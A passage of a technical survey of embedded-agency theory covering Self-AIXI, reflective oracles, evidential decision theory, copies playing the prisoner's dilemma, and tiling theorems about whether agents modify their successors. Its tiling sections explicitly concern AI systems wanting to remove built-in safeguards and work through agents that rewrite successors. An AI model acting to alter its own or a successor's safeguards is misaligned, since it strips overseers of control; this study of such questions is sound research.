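Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI, which has two models. Its environment model is the same kind of weighted average of hypotheses that AIXI uses. Its self-model is a weighted average of policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act after each history. The agent updates both by Bayes' rule, using its own past acts as data for the self-model. For each act a that it could perform after history h, it works out

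Q(h, a) = the expected discounted reward if it performs a now and afterwards acts as its self-model predicts.

It then performs the act with the highest Q. It optimizes only the present act and never searches for the best later ones.

For example, suppose a controller has to turn three valves in the right order every night. Success is worth 1, and a single mistake makes the night worth 0. At first, the self-model gives a 1/2 chance that the controller will turn each later valve correctly. Turning the first valve correctly is therefore worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is better than 0, so the controller does it. Turning the second correctly is then worth 1/2, and turning the third correctly is worth 1, so it does both. The self-model updates on the three correct turns, and after enough nights it predicts them with near certainty. The value of turning the first valve correctly rises toward 1, which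 is the value a planner would have calculated at the start.

The design idealizes a method used in game-playing programs such as MuZero, which train a network to predict the moves their own search picks. Catt and colleagues also compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three test environments and equally well in the other two.

### Is the agent on its own list?

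The proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI requires two assumptions about the agent's beliefs. The first is that the agent's own policy is among the policies in its self-model. Without this assumption, the agent is not guaranteed to learn to predict itself. Catt and colleagues do not construct a class of policies that contains the policy of the agent using it, so they leave open the single-agent version of the grain of truth problem.

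Reflective oracles solve this problem for self-prediction much as they do for games with several players. Wyeth and colleagues build Self-AIXI's self-model from the same class of policies as in those games, and show that Self-AIXI itself then belongs to that class, even if its environment uses the same oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues also correct a formula in the 2023 paper that fails to update Self-AIXI's self-model on the act it is evaluating. They think the omission was unintended, since the rest of the paper includes the update. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be a careful controller, which checks the gauge on 90% of nights, or a careless one, which checks on 10%. If it considers skipping tonight's check and updates on having skipped it, the probability that it is careful falls to 10%, and its predicted chance of checking tomorrow falls from 50% to 18%. Without the update,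 that chance stays at 50%. An agent that updates follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT), which recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, while one that doesn't update follows a one-step form of causal decision theory.

### A policy that never gets tested

The second assumption concerns situations that the agent avoids. Suppose the valve controller can also switch on a pump, which is worth 0.4 for the night. At the start the first valve is worth only 1/4, so the controller uses the pump. It does the same every night, so its self-model gets no data on how it turns valves, even though it would have turned all three correctly.

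Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The agent's *shortfall* in a situation is the best achievable value there minus the value of what it is predicted to do. The assumption is that even after the single act that would increase the expected shortfall most, the shortfall is on average at most 1 + α times what it was before, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor for each step. In the example, the night's shortfall is 0.6 with the pump but 0.75 after the first valve, because the self-model predicts that the agent may not make the next two turns.

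Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic classes of environments. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an ordinary counterexample called "sink or swim". An agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another, but it is not certain that it won't choose to sink once it is in the water. Reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent gives itself only a 40% chance of swimming, it values jumping in at 0.4, so it stays ashore and never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim, and would carry out that plan.

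Exploration removes the need for the assumption. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), Self-AIXI picks a random act with some small probability τ and otherwise chooses as before, so each act always has a probability of at least τ divided by the number of acts. With two acts and τ = 0.1, this minimum is 0.05, so any sequence of three acts has a probability of at least 1/8,000. The agent's error about what would follow such a sequence is then at most about 8,000 times its overall error. If the agent's policy is on its own list, its overall error shrinks to 0, and so does its error about the sequence, even if it hasn't tried it.

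Kim and Lee then compare the agent with the best possible policy over the next L steps. The agent's losses at each step eventually become small, and everything after step L counts for at most γᴸ of the total, which is under 1% if γ is 0.9 and L is 44. The agent therefore eventually comes within some ε of the best achievable value. This ε depends on τ and cannot fall to 0, because the agent never stops taking occasional random actions. The valve controller would eventually learn that it is competent, but occasional random moves are risky for a swimmer in deep water.

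The main agent in their paper, AIQI, has no environment model. It learns to predict the total reward that will follow each act, given the history so far. This is also self-prediction, because that reward depends on what the agent does later. Kim and Lee prove a similar guarantee for AIQI, again using reflective oracles to put the right prediction on its list. They also prove that AIQI can go wrong when another policy produced its history. For example, a new controller that learned from its predecessor's records would value each act as though the predecessor would make the later choices.

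### Acts and percepts in one sequence

Self-AIXI still models itself and the world separately. An alternative is to treat the history as a single sequence of actions and percepts (observations paired with rewards) and predict all of it with one distribution. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows that ordinary Solomonoff induction is unreliable for such joint prediction. Even in a very simple environment, where each reward repeats the agent's last action, some sequences of actions keep the predictor from ever fully learning the rule. Nobody knows whether an agent relying on these predictions would ever choose such a sequence. The usual guarantee does not apply to the agent, because it is not computable enough to be among its own hypotheses.

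Wyeth's agent, "self-reflective AIXI", uses the reflective version of Solomonoff induction instead. Let ξ be its distribution over sequences of acts and percepts. After history h it performs an act a that maximizes

the expected discounted reward under ξ, given h followed by a.

This is EDT applied one step at a time. The agent conditions on its current action, and ξ predicts its later actions along with everything else.

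Whether the agent uses one distribution or two makes little difference. If Self-AIXI's two models share the oracle, together they form an oracle machine that generates acts and percepts, so the single distribution ξ gives that machine positive weight. Conversely, ξ's predictions of acts are one of the policies in Self-AIXI's self-model, and its predictions of percepts are one of the environments in the environment model. ξ and Self-AIXI's combined models therefore each assign every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. An agent can start out treating itself as either separate from the world or part of it, and learn that the opposite is true.

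Predicting its own later actions helps an agent when it will not fully control them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms because it assumes it will act as planned. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that its actions go wrong there and stay out. But because it can distrust its own actions, it can also start out distrusting them in the water.

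### The self-trust assumption

Wyeth asks how much an agent of this kind has to believe about itself to choose as well as a planner. Let ψ be the true environment, let π be the agent's own policy, and let ψ^π(h) be the probability of history h when π acts in ψ. The self-trust assumption is that, for some small δ and every finite history h,

ξ(h) ≥ (1 − δ) × ψ^π(h).

The agent gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that the environment is ψ and that the agent will keep choosing by its present rule, but it does not assume that its later choices will be good.

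If the agent's beliefs match ψ^π exactly, after every history, its choices are optimal. Let V(h) be the expected discounted reward of continuing with π after h. The agent picks the act that looks best on the assumption that it will follow π afterwards, and this assumption is correct. So

V(h) = the maximum over acts a of the expected value of r + γV(hae),

where e is the next percept and r is the reward in it. The same equation applies to V(hae), so one can substitute it into itself. After n substitutions, V(h) is the value of choosing the best act at each of the next n steps, followed by a remainder that counts for at most γⁿ. No plan can do better over those n steps, and the remainder vanishes as n grows. The agent therefore does as well as if it had searched the whole tree of possible futures, although it only ever compares its present acts.

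The words "after every history" are essential. Wyeth first announced a theorem that an agent satisfying the inequality with a small enough δ is nearly optimal in a deterministic environment. He later marked the proof as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it never takes, and he does not think the theorem is true as stated.

The sink-or-swim example shows the problem. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will stay ashore, and almost all of the remaining weight δ is on the hypothesis that it jumps in and sinks. Its main hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 0, so when the agent conditions on jumping, only the other hypotheses remain, and it expects to sink. It therefore stays ashore, as it predicted. The inequality holds however small δ is, but the agent gets 0.5 when it could have had 1.

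If the agent were instead nearly certain that it would jump in and swim, jumping would look best and that prediction would also come true. Both beliefs are self-fulfilling, like the several equilibria of the dam game. This may be why Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles, which favor the solutions that are best for the agents, could repair the theorem.

The agent can also lose trust in its own rule. When two acts are equally good, it picks either with equal probability, and a rival hypothesis may predict the choice by chance. Each correct prediction doubles the rival's odds against the agent's rule. If δ is 0.001 and one rival has all of that weight, ten correct predictions in a row make it about as probable as the agent's rule. Such runs are rare, but the guarantee also requires someone to raise the weight of one hypothesis in the prior by hand, which Wyeth finds clumsy.

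### A predictor that its own hypotheses consult

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the same idea for several agents that learn about one another. Its agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which generates both an agent's actions and its percepts. The framework requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history has positive probability, so that the agent can always condition on an action. Including one universe in which everything is random meets this requirement.

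Unlike Wyeth's agent, the ideal agent in this framework plans its later acts instead of predicting them, so it would jump in and swim. But it still treats each act it performs, or considers performing, as evidence about which universe it is in.

The paper uses either a reflective oracle or a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, to put such agents on their own lists. A reflective oracle answers questions about any machine, and agents use those answers to build a predictor. The new construction starts from the predictor, which is a weighted average over a large class of programs, including all computable universes. These programs can consult the predictor's forecasts while they run, so the hypotheses include universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

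The paper proves that the inductor exists, and a small example shows what makes that plausible. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with equal weight. One always outputs 1. The other looks up the predictor's probability x that the next bit is 1, and outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The predictor's forecast must equal the average of the two:

x = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (1 − x).

The solution is x = 2/3, which is a correct forecast even though one hypothesis works against it.

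If programs could react abruptly to exact forecasts, there might be no forecast that remains correct after the programs react to it. Logical inductors avoid this problem because their traders' orders change gradually as the forecasts change. Reflective oracles avoid it by randomizing their answers when a probability is exactly at the threshold.

Agents that use the inductor to predict one another still seem to need a shared reference point. They all use the same predictor, just as players with a reflective oracle must all use the same oracle.

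### Equilibria that depend on beliefs about oneself

If each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the correct ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the agents' behavior then approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including how its actions relate to those of other agents. The theorem allows a small error ε, as Kalai and Lehrer's does.

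This differs from a Nash equilibrium because an agent may treat its own action as evidence of what the others are doing. Agents' beliefs can also be wrong about actions that nobody takes, since no experience corrects them. The paper therefore defines a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent responds to the actual similarities between the agents, and proves convergence to it only under additional conditions.

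### One prisoner's dilemma, three kinds of agent

Two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | $2 | $0 |
| It defects | $3 | $1 |

First, suppose both players are the causal agents that ask a reflective oracle one question. If the copy cooperates with probability c, an agent expects 2c dollars from cooperating and 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c dollars from defecting, which is $1 more whatever c is. If cooperating is act 1 and $3 counts as a utility of 1, the utility of cooperating minus that of defecting is −1/3, and the machine that the agent asks about outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0, both agents defect, and each gets $1.

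FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues described in 2014, uses proofs. It reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. When it plays a copy, it might seem that each would wait for the other's proof and that neither would find one. But let C₁ and C₂ mean that the first and second program cooperate. Leaving aside limits on the length of the search, Peano arithmetic proves

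C₁ ↔ □C₂ and C₂ ↔ □C₁.

Now let A be the sentence "C₁ and C₂".

1. If A is provable, then C₁ and C₂ are both provable, so □A implies □C₁ and □C₂.
2. By the two equivalences, □C₁ implies C₂ and □C₂ implies C₁.
3. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves A.

Both programs find the proof, cooperate and get $2. The theorem that stops a proof-based agent from approving its successor makes this cooperation possible. The argument uses only the two equivalences, so the programs need not be identical. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because a sound theory cannot prove that such a program cooperates. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets $2 when it could have gotten $3 by defecting.

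The evidential agent needs neither a proof nor its opponent's code. Suppose it considers three hypotheses:

- both players run a program that cooperates (45%);
- both players run a program that defects (45%);
- each player acts on its own fair coin flip (10%).

If the agent conditions on cooperating, the probability that the other agent cooperates is 0.475/0.5 = 95%. If it conditions on defecting, that probability is 5%. Cooperating is then worth 0.95 × $2 = $1.90, and defecting is worth 0.05 × $3 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.10, so the agent cooperates. A causal decision theory agent with the same beliefs does not update its hypotheses on its own act, so it gives the other a 50% chance of cooperating in either case. It values cooperating at $1 and defecting at $2, so it defects.

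With these payoffs, an evidential agent cooperates only if doing so raises the other agent's probability of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that a preference for simple hypotheses favors such correlations, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The paper also proves that a universal prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment. But the theorem guarantees only a positive amount of information, which could be far less than a 50-point difference requires.

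Learning can also weaken the correlation. Suppose the copies play many rounds and always cooperate. Each becomes almost certain that it will cooperate again, so what it expects to happen if it defects depends entirely on how it explains a rare slip. If it is 90% confident that the copies slip independently, it expects its copy to cooperate about 90% of the time even when it defects. Defecting is then worth about 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $1 = $2.80 in the current round, compared with about $2 for cooperating. If it is instead 90% confident that the copies slip together, defecting is worth only $1.20. The rounds in which both cooperated provide almost no evidence about which explanation is right.

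Permanent defection can also be a subjective embedded equilibrium between copies. If each copy believes that the other would defect even if it cooperated itself, both defect and neither tests the belief. Wyeth points out that his agent never has to condition on an event of probability 0, but he leaves open what happens when learning makes an act extremely improbable. He also expects that games against copies would call for a specially chosen cooperative oracle, which he had not yet studied.

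### Acting on good news

The main objection to EDT is that it does not distinguish causing an outcome from getting evidence of it. The agent's act has no causal effect on the copy's. The agent gets $1 more by defecting whatever the copy does, and cooperating only gives it evidence that the copy cooperates too.

Defenders of EDT answer that evidential agents leave the game with $2 each and causal agents with $1. A causal theorist can reply that the evidential agents were lucky to have cooperative opponents, and that either of them would have got $3 by defecting. This reply is weak when the players are exact copies that run deterministically, because they always make the same choice and so neither ever gets $3. It is stronger when the players are only similar.

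A standard counterexample to EDT involves a gene that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking and does not know whether they have the gene seems to have no reason to abstain. But smoking would be evidence that they have it, so EDT appears to tell them not to smoke. The usual reply is that the gene influences the choice through the desire to smoke, which the person can notice before choosing. Once they take that desire into account, smoking gives no further evidence of the gene, and EDT lets them smoke.

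This reply also weakens the case for cooperating with one's copies. If an agent already knows the probability that each copy will cooperate, and each copy makes its own random draw, then the agent learns nothing more about the other copy's act from its own. It should then defect, for the same reason that the smoker may smoke. Its act is evidence about the other's only while it is unsure how likely it is to cooperate, or if the copies' choices are linked in some way that its self-knowledge does not capture.

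*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites two philosophical defenses of its approach. Arif Ahmed constructs cases in which causal decision theory, but not evidential decision theory, leads an agent to choose inconsistently over time. Wolfgang Spohn argues that decisions can be rational when they take account of causal links between the players' decision processes, which would justify cooperation without abandoning causal reasoning altogether.

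The paper also gives two practical reasons for using EDT. It makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it needs only conditional probabilities, which current sequence-prediction models already estimate. These are good reasons to study evidential agents, but a causal theorist can accept them and still say that an agent shouldn't choose an act using its probabilities for the world *given* that act.

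## Whether an agent leaves its successor unchanged (2025–2026)

Without settling that dispute, one can still compare decision theories by asking whether an agent that follows a theory would choose to keep following it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat a yes as a strict condition on rationality, since a theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. They also have a practical reason, which is that someone who builds safeguards into an AI system needs the system not to want to remove them.

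Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance to modify it, the earlier moment does not prefer to do so. Indifference therefore counts as trust, and whether one moment trusts another depends on which modifications are available. Armstrong's 2013 result that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief had removed an obstacle, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues offer several such proofs, which they describe as sketches.

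### Choosing as if in advance

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. UDT differs from causal and evidential decision theory in a problem called counterfactual mugging, where a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Causal and evidential agents update on seeing heads, after which paying can only lose them money, so they refuse. A UDT agent evaluates the policy of paying by its prior probabilities, which give an expected value of 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45, so it pays.

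Before the flip, the causal and evidential agents would do the same calculation, so they would want to turn themselves into agents that pay. The UDT agent already pays and has no reason to change.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. For each observation o, it picks the act a with the highest value of

E(utility | I respond to o with a),

where E is the expectation under the prior. Dai found that this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of having done so, learns that this is now the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 if it chose green both times, $5 if it chose red both times, and otherwise nothing. If q is the probability that it presses green in the other round, green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q). Red therefore looks better whenever q is below 1/3, and an agent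 whose prior says that it will probably press red does so in both rounds.

In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, in which an agent chooses the policy π, a response to every possible observation, that maximizes E(utility | my policy is π). The agent compares "green both times" with "red both times" directly and takes the $10.

### A very short theorem

Demski and colleagues ask whether UDT 1.1 would modify itself, and they begin by defining the policy that a self-modifying agent ends up following. Each self-modifying act changes the agent's responses to some other observations, and each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves those responses unchanged. For example, if a robot can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to do so. They construct the *effective policy* eff(π) by replacing each self-modifying act with its counterpart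 and writing the changes the act would have made directly into the policy, repeating this until no self-modifying acts remain.

For example, an agent might have the policy "tonight, overwrite the dawn version so that it opens the sluice; at dawn, if not overwritten, keep it shut". Its effective policy is then "tonight, pretend to overwrite the dawn version; at dawn, open the sluice". The definition assumes that the replacements always lead to a single result, which excludes modifications that undo one another in a loop. It also covers only modifications that are certain to work.

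The theorem needs one assumption, *Policy Fairness*, which says that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because an environment could otherwise punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged. An environment can fairly punish an agent for walking east, which the agent can avoid, but not for being written in C++.

For any self-modifying policy π, applying the procedure again to eff(π) changes nothing, so π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, they are therefore equally good. Since eff(π) does not self-modify, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that self-modifies.

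Policy Fairness nearly implies this conclusion by itself, because it makes rewriting oneself to follow a policy worth exactly as much as following that policy from the start. The proof adds only that UDT 1.1 can follow any such policy from the start, since it chooses among all policies. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in a single maximization, so no decision depends on trusting a later one. This also violates the Vingean principle, since a realistic agent cannot work out in advance what to do in every situation it might meet.

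### Assuming that one's choices fit together

UDT 1.0 looks more promising, because it chooses each response while uncertain about the others. But in the two-button case, a UDT 1.0 agent might prefer to rewrite itself into UDT 1.1, so a tiling theorem has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first do this with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's responses, judged individually, looks at least as good as the agent's own response.

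The agent that presses red twice violates this assumption. Pressing green both times is a better policy than its own, but when each round is judged separately, pressing green looks worse than pressing red.

The proof from both assumptions is again short. Suppose that at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying act to every ordinary one. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to this observation looks at least as good as the self-modifying act. But that response is an ordinary act, which contradicts the strict preference.

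The agent here trusts itself because it believes its decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". The proof does not depend on how the agent makes decisions.

### Knowing the rule but not the act

Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its own procedure. Let U(a, b) be the expected utility, under the prior, of doing a tonight and b at dawn. Let m be a self-modification available tonight that forces the dawn version to do b₀, and let n be its harmless twin. The theorem has five assumptions:

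- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: m is worth exactly U(n, b₀).
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: if the agent supposes that the dawn version will do its half of the best pair of acts, whatever that is, it expects at least as much utility as the best pair would give.
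- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the dawn act that looks best when judged singly is also the dawn half of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that the dawn version will do whatever looks best when judged singly.

The last of these gives the agent its own rule but not the result of applying it. The proof compares m with the ordinary acts, meaning those that are not self-modifications:

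1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth U(n, b₀).
2. That is at most the value of the best pair (a, b) in which a is an ordinary act.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the value of that pair is at most what the agent can expect from some ordinary act tonight, supposing that the dawn version does its half of the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, this is the same as supposing that the dawn version does whatever looks best when judged singly.
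5. The agent already knows that the dawn version will do this, so the supposition adds nothing.

So m is worth no more than the best ordinary act tonight. The argument works without specifying which act the dawn version will choose, as the Vingean principle requires.

The proof still depends heavily on two of its assumptions. Action Coordination excludes the two-button problem by making the agent certain that acts chosen separately fit together. An earlier version of the proof, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, made the stronger assumption that learning one's response to a different observation never changes which act is best.

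Faith in Joint Argmax is the more demanding of the two. Suppose the expected utility is 0.8 if the dawn version sets the sluice high and 0.4 if it sets it low. The agent has not finished calculating these figures, and it gives a 70% chance that the setting it calculates to be best will be high and a 30% chance that it will be low. It therefore values leaving the choice to the dawn version at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. A rewrite that forces the high setting is worth 0.8, so under its rule the agent prefers the rewrite. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this case by requiring the agent to value the unknown choice at 0.8 or more.

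Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. An agent that overestimates its later choices also satisfies the assumption, so the theorem doesn't distinguish justified self-trust from overconfidence.

They expect that the limits on self-modification can be relaxed considerably, but not removed entirely for agents that learn. A permanent self-modification keeps having consequences, so an agent never sees all of them and cannot learn from experience whether such changes are good.

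### A prior that has not finished thinking

The third theorem uses nested expectations, so it needs a prior that can describe itself. Christiano's self-describing distribution could serve as this prior, but no program can compute it. Logical inductors are computable and come to trust their later estimates. However, UDT acts on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's first prices can be almost anything.

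A bad prior would do less harm if the agent ignored it whenever nothing depended on it. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased. Every bias is equally likely at the start, and the agent sees some practice flips before the real one. There are two ways for the predictor to decide whether to pay on tails:

- If it considers only what the agent would do after the practice flips that actually occurred, UDT 1.1 estimates the bias from those flips and pays on heads if the probability of heads is below 10/11.
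- If it pays with the overall probability that the agent would hand over the $10, averaged over every possible run of practice flips, UDT 1.1 disregards the flips it saw and pays as if the coin were fair.

So the agent uses the evidence exactly when the predictor does. Ideally, an agent would treat the results of its own calculations the same way and stick to its original beliefs only when it had a reason to. But it isn't obvious what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. One could treat the agent's entire state of belief as the observation, but a sentence that lists all of an inductor's later prices is far longer than any sentence it currently prices. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished modification that assigns probabilities to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more consistency conditions would yield a tiling theorem for a computable but still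 unrealistic version of UDT 1.0.

There has been no settled advance since. In working notes on a follow-up, Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2025) tries to improve the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate, and reports that his first proof sketch was wrong. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a web note with no named author and no sign of peer review, claims to replace the assumption in its title with an error that averages to zero as the agent learns.

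### Two buttons and an oracle

Demski and colleagues do not consider reflective oracles, but one can work out how agents with such an oracle would do on the same test. Let two of the causal agents that ask one question play the two-button game, one in each round, with green as act 1. If $10 has utility 1, then $5 has utility 0.5. When the other agent presses green, the machine that an agent asks about flips a coin with bias (1 − 0 + 1)/2 = 1. When the other agent presses red, the bias is (0 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25. If the other agent presses green with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability

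q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.75q,

which is above 1/2 exactly when q is above 1/3. Reflective oracles correspond to Nash equilibria, as Fallenstein and colleagues proved, so there are three possibilities:

| Each agent presses green | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| always | $10 |
| never | $5 |
| with probability 1/3 | about $3.33 |

In the last case, both press green one time in nine and both press red four times in nine, and otherwise they get nothing.

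Now suppose the oracle selects red, and someone offers the first agent an extra option that is missing from the second agent's world model. The first agent can press green and rewrite the second agent to press green too. This is worth 1, while pressing red is worth 0.5. The coin that compares them has bias (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the oracle returns 1 and the first agent rewrites its successor. The design therefore does not tile. Telling the second agent about the offer may not help. If the first agent is certain to rewrite the second, the second agent's own choice doesn't affect its payoff, so the oracle may still select red.

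With an oracle that selects green, the same two programs would not rewrite each other, since a rewrite could at best match the $10 they already get. Whether these agents tile therefore depends on the oracle, which is not part of their code. Adding a little noise to the oracle, as in the trembling-hand proposal, does not remove the red equilibrium, because a slight chance that the other agent presses green isn't enough to make pressing green worthwhile. Choosing the oracle based on the players' payoffs under it would remove that equilibrium.

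Giving both agents exactly the same information doesn't remove it either. If the two rounds look identical, UDT 1.0 has only one response to choose, so it compares pressing green both times with pressing red both times and picks green. Two causal agents that ask the oracle the same question still each treat the other's press as fixed while varying their own, and both can press red.

Proof-based agents do better here. Suppose each agent presses green if it can prove "if I press green, we win the $10", and otherwise presses red. Löb's theorem then implies that both press green, just as it implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate.

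This success depends on the goal, however. If the goal is to win at least $5, and the agents look first for a proof that pressing red achieves it, the same argument shows that both press red.

### Handing over a decision

Delegation reverses the result. Suppose the reservoir program can act alone tonight, which is worth 0.6, or leave the decision to an equally powerful version of itself that runs at dawn. The dawn version will choose between two valves, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3, and telling them apart takes a long calculation.

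If the program has a reflective oracle, its dawn version asks whether the left valve is better than the right one. The coin in that question has bias (0.7 − 0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.7 if the left valve is better and 0.3 if the right one is. Either way, the oracle's answer leads it to the better valve. In tonight's world model, handing over means running the dawn version's code, which asks its one question and gets 0.7. Tonight's coin therefore has bias

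(0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55,

so the oracle answers 1 and the program hands over. It has nothing to gain by rewriting the dawn version first, since no rewrite can get more than 0.7 from these valves.

The same reasoning works for any finite sequence of such agents if they share a utility function and an oracle, each knows what the earlier ones did, and nothing in the environment predicts them. The last agent makes the best choice available, so the one before has no reason to change it, and so on back to the first. The two-button case doesn't meet these conditions because the second agent doesn't know what the first one pressed. If it did, it would press the same color, and the first agent would press green.

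Now suppose the program acts only on proofs, with acting alone as its fallback. It has to prove that handing over is worth at least 0.6. It knows that the dawn version turns a valve only after proving that doing so is worth at least 0.6. So for each valve v, it needs

□(dawn turns v → utility is at least 0.6) → (dawn turns v → utility is at least 0.6).

By Löb's theorem, its theory proves this only if it proves the part after the main arrow outright. That part is true of both valves because the dawn version never turns the bad one. The theory can prove it by going through the dawn version's whole calculation, but the program cannot finish that before dawn, so it acts alone and gets 0.6.

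*Working through a small tiling result* proposes a repair, using a puzzle about bots. Each bot either decides whether to take some chocolate or reads another bot's code and decides whether to accept it as a successor. The designer wants a bot that accepts a wide range of successors but is still *good*, meaning that every bot in every chain of successors starting with it takes the chocolate when offered. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts exactly those successors that it can prove are good.

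This bot cannot accept a copy of itself. It would have to prove that every provably good bot is good, including bots that refuse chocolate. Its theory proves that such bots are not good, so the bot would be proving that its theory is consistent.

The repair changes what the bot must prove. Call a bot *good\** if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good\*. Arithmetic can express this definition because it refers to itself only inside "provably". A bot that accepts exactly the provably good\* successors meets the second condition by design. It can prove this about itself, so it accepts its own copy. It also accepts the original bot, which could not accept itself.

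In the delegation case, the program would only have to prove that the dawn version will have a proof that its choice is worth at least 0.6. The dawn version's code guarantees that, so the program hands over. But the repair lowers the standard, since the program still cannot infer that the outcome will be worth at least 0.6. That inference requires trusting proofs in general, though people who believe the theory is sound can make it for the program. The new bot also rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a proof exists. The post calls the method brittle and credits the idea to a suggestion made thirteen years earlier.

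### How much the oracle agent foresees

The oracle agent hands over to its successor without difficulty, but it is less clear that it does so in the way the Vingean principle requires. It decides by making one comparison, between handing over and acting alone. The agent cannot learn from the oracle's answer which valve the dawn version will turn, so it reasons only about "whatever my successor does".

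But tonight's version could easily find out by using a binary search to estimate the probability that the dawn version turns the left valve. It could learn in moments anything the dawn version will calculate in six hours. It cannot predict the oracle's random draws or any facts that arrive in the meantime, such as the gauge reading, so it averages over the possibilities, knowing what its successor would do in each. MIRI's complaint that ordinary expected utility theory lets an agent deduce what every option leads to in each possible world also applies here.

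So the oracle agent formally follows the principle but doesn't model the situation that motivates it, in which the successor has thought of something the agent has not. The oracle provides the equivalent of the third theorem's Faith in Joint Argmax without a separate assumption. The agent values its successor's unknown choice correctly because the oracle's answers already account for that choice. The oracle doesn't provide Action Coordination, as the red equilibrium shows.

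### Waiting forever

An agent that trusts its successors may leave everything to them, as in the procrastination paradox. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem for proof-based agents: if each theory in an infinite sequence proves the next one sound, none of the theories can be true of the natural numbers.

Agents with a reflective oracle can also wait forever, as in the earlier button example. If they all wait, a search for a later agent that presses the button never stops, so the oracle may answer as if the search had succeeded.

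*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version of this problem that can occur even if only programs that stop are allowed. Let Aᵢ be the machine that decides whether agent i presses, and let Bᵢ report whether agent i or a later agent presses. Bᵢ uses the oracle to produce a random bit with the same distribution as "Aᵢ presses or Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1", so it doesn't have to run through the line. The binary search it uses, which Fallenstein and colleagues use for prediction, stops with probability 1. Agent i must press if Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability below 1; otherwise it may press or not.

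Suppose some Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then so does Bᵢ₊₁, because Bᵢ outputs 1 at least as often as Bᵢ₊₁ does. Agent i therefore has to press, which makes Bᵢ output 1 with certainty and contradicts the assumption. So every Bᵢ outputs 1 with certainty, which leaves every agent free to wait. If they all wait, each report is correct given the next one, although nobody ever presses.

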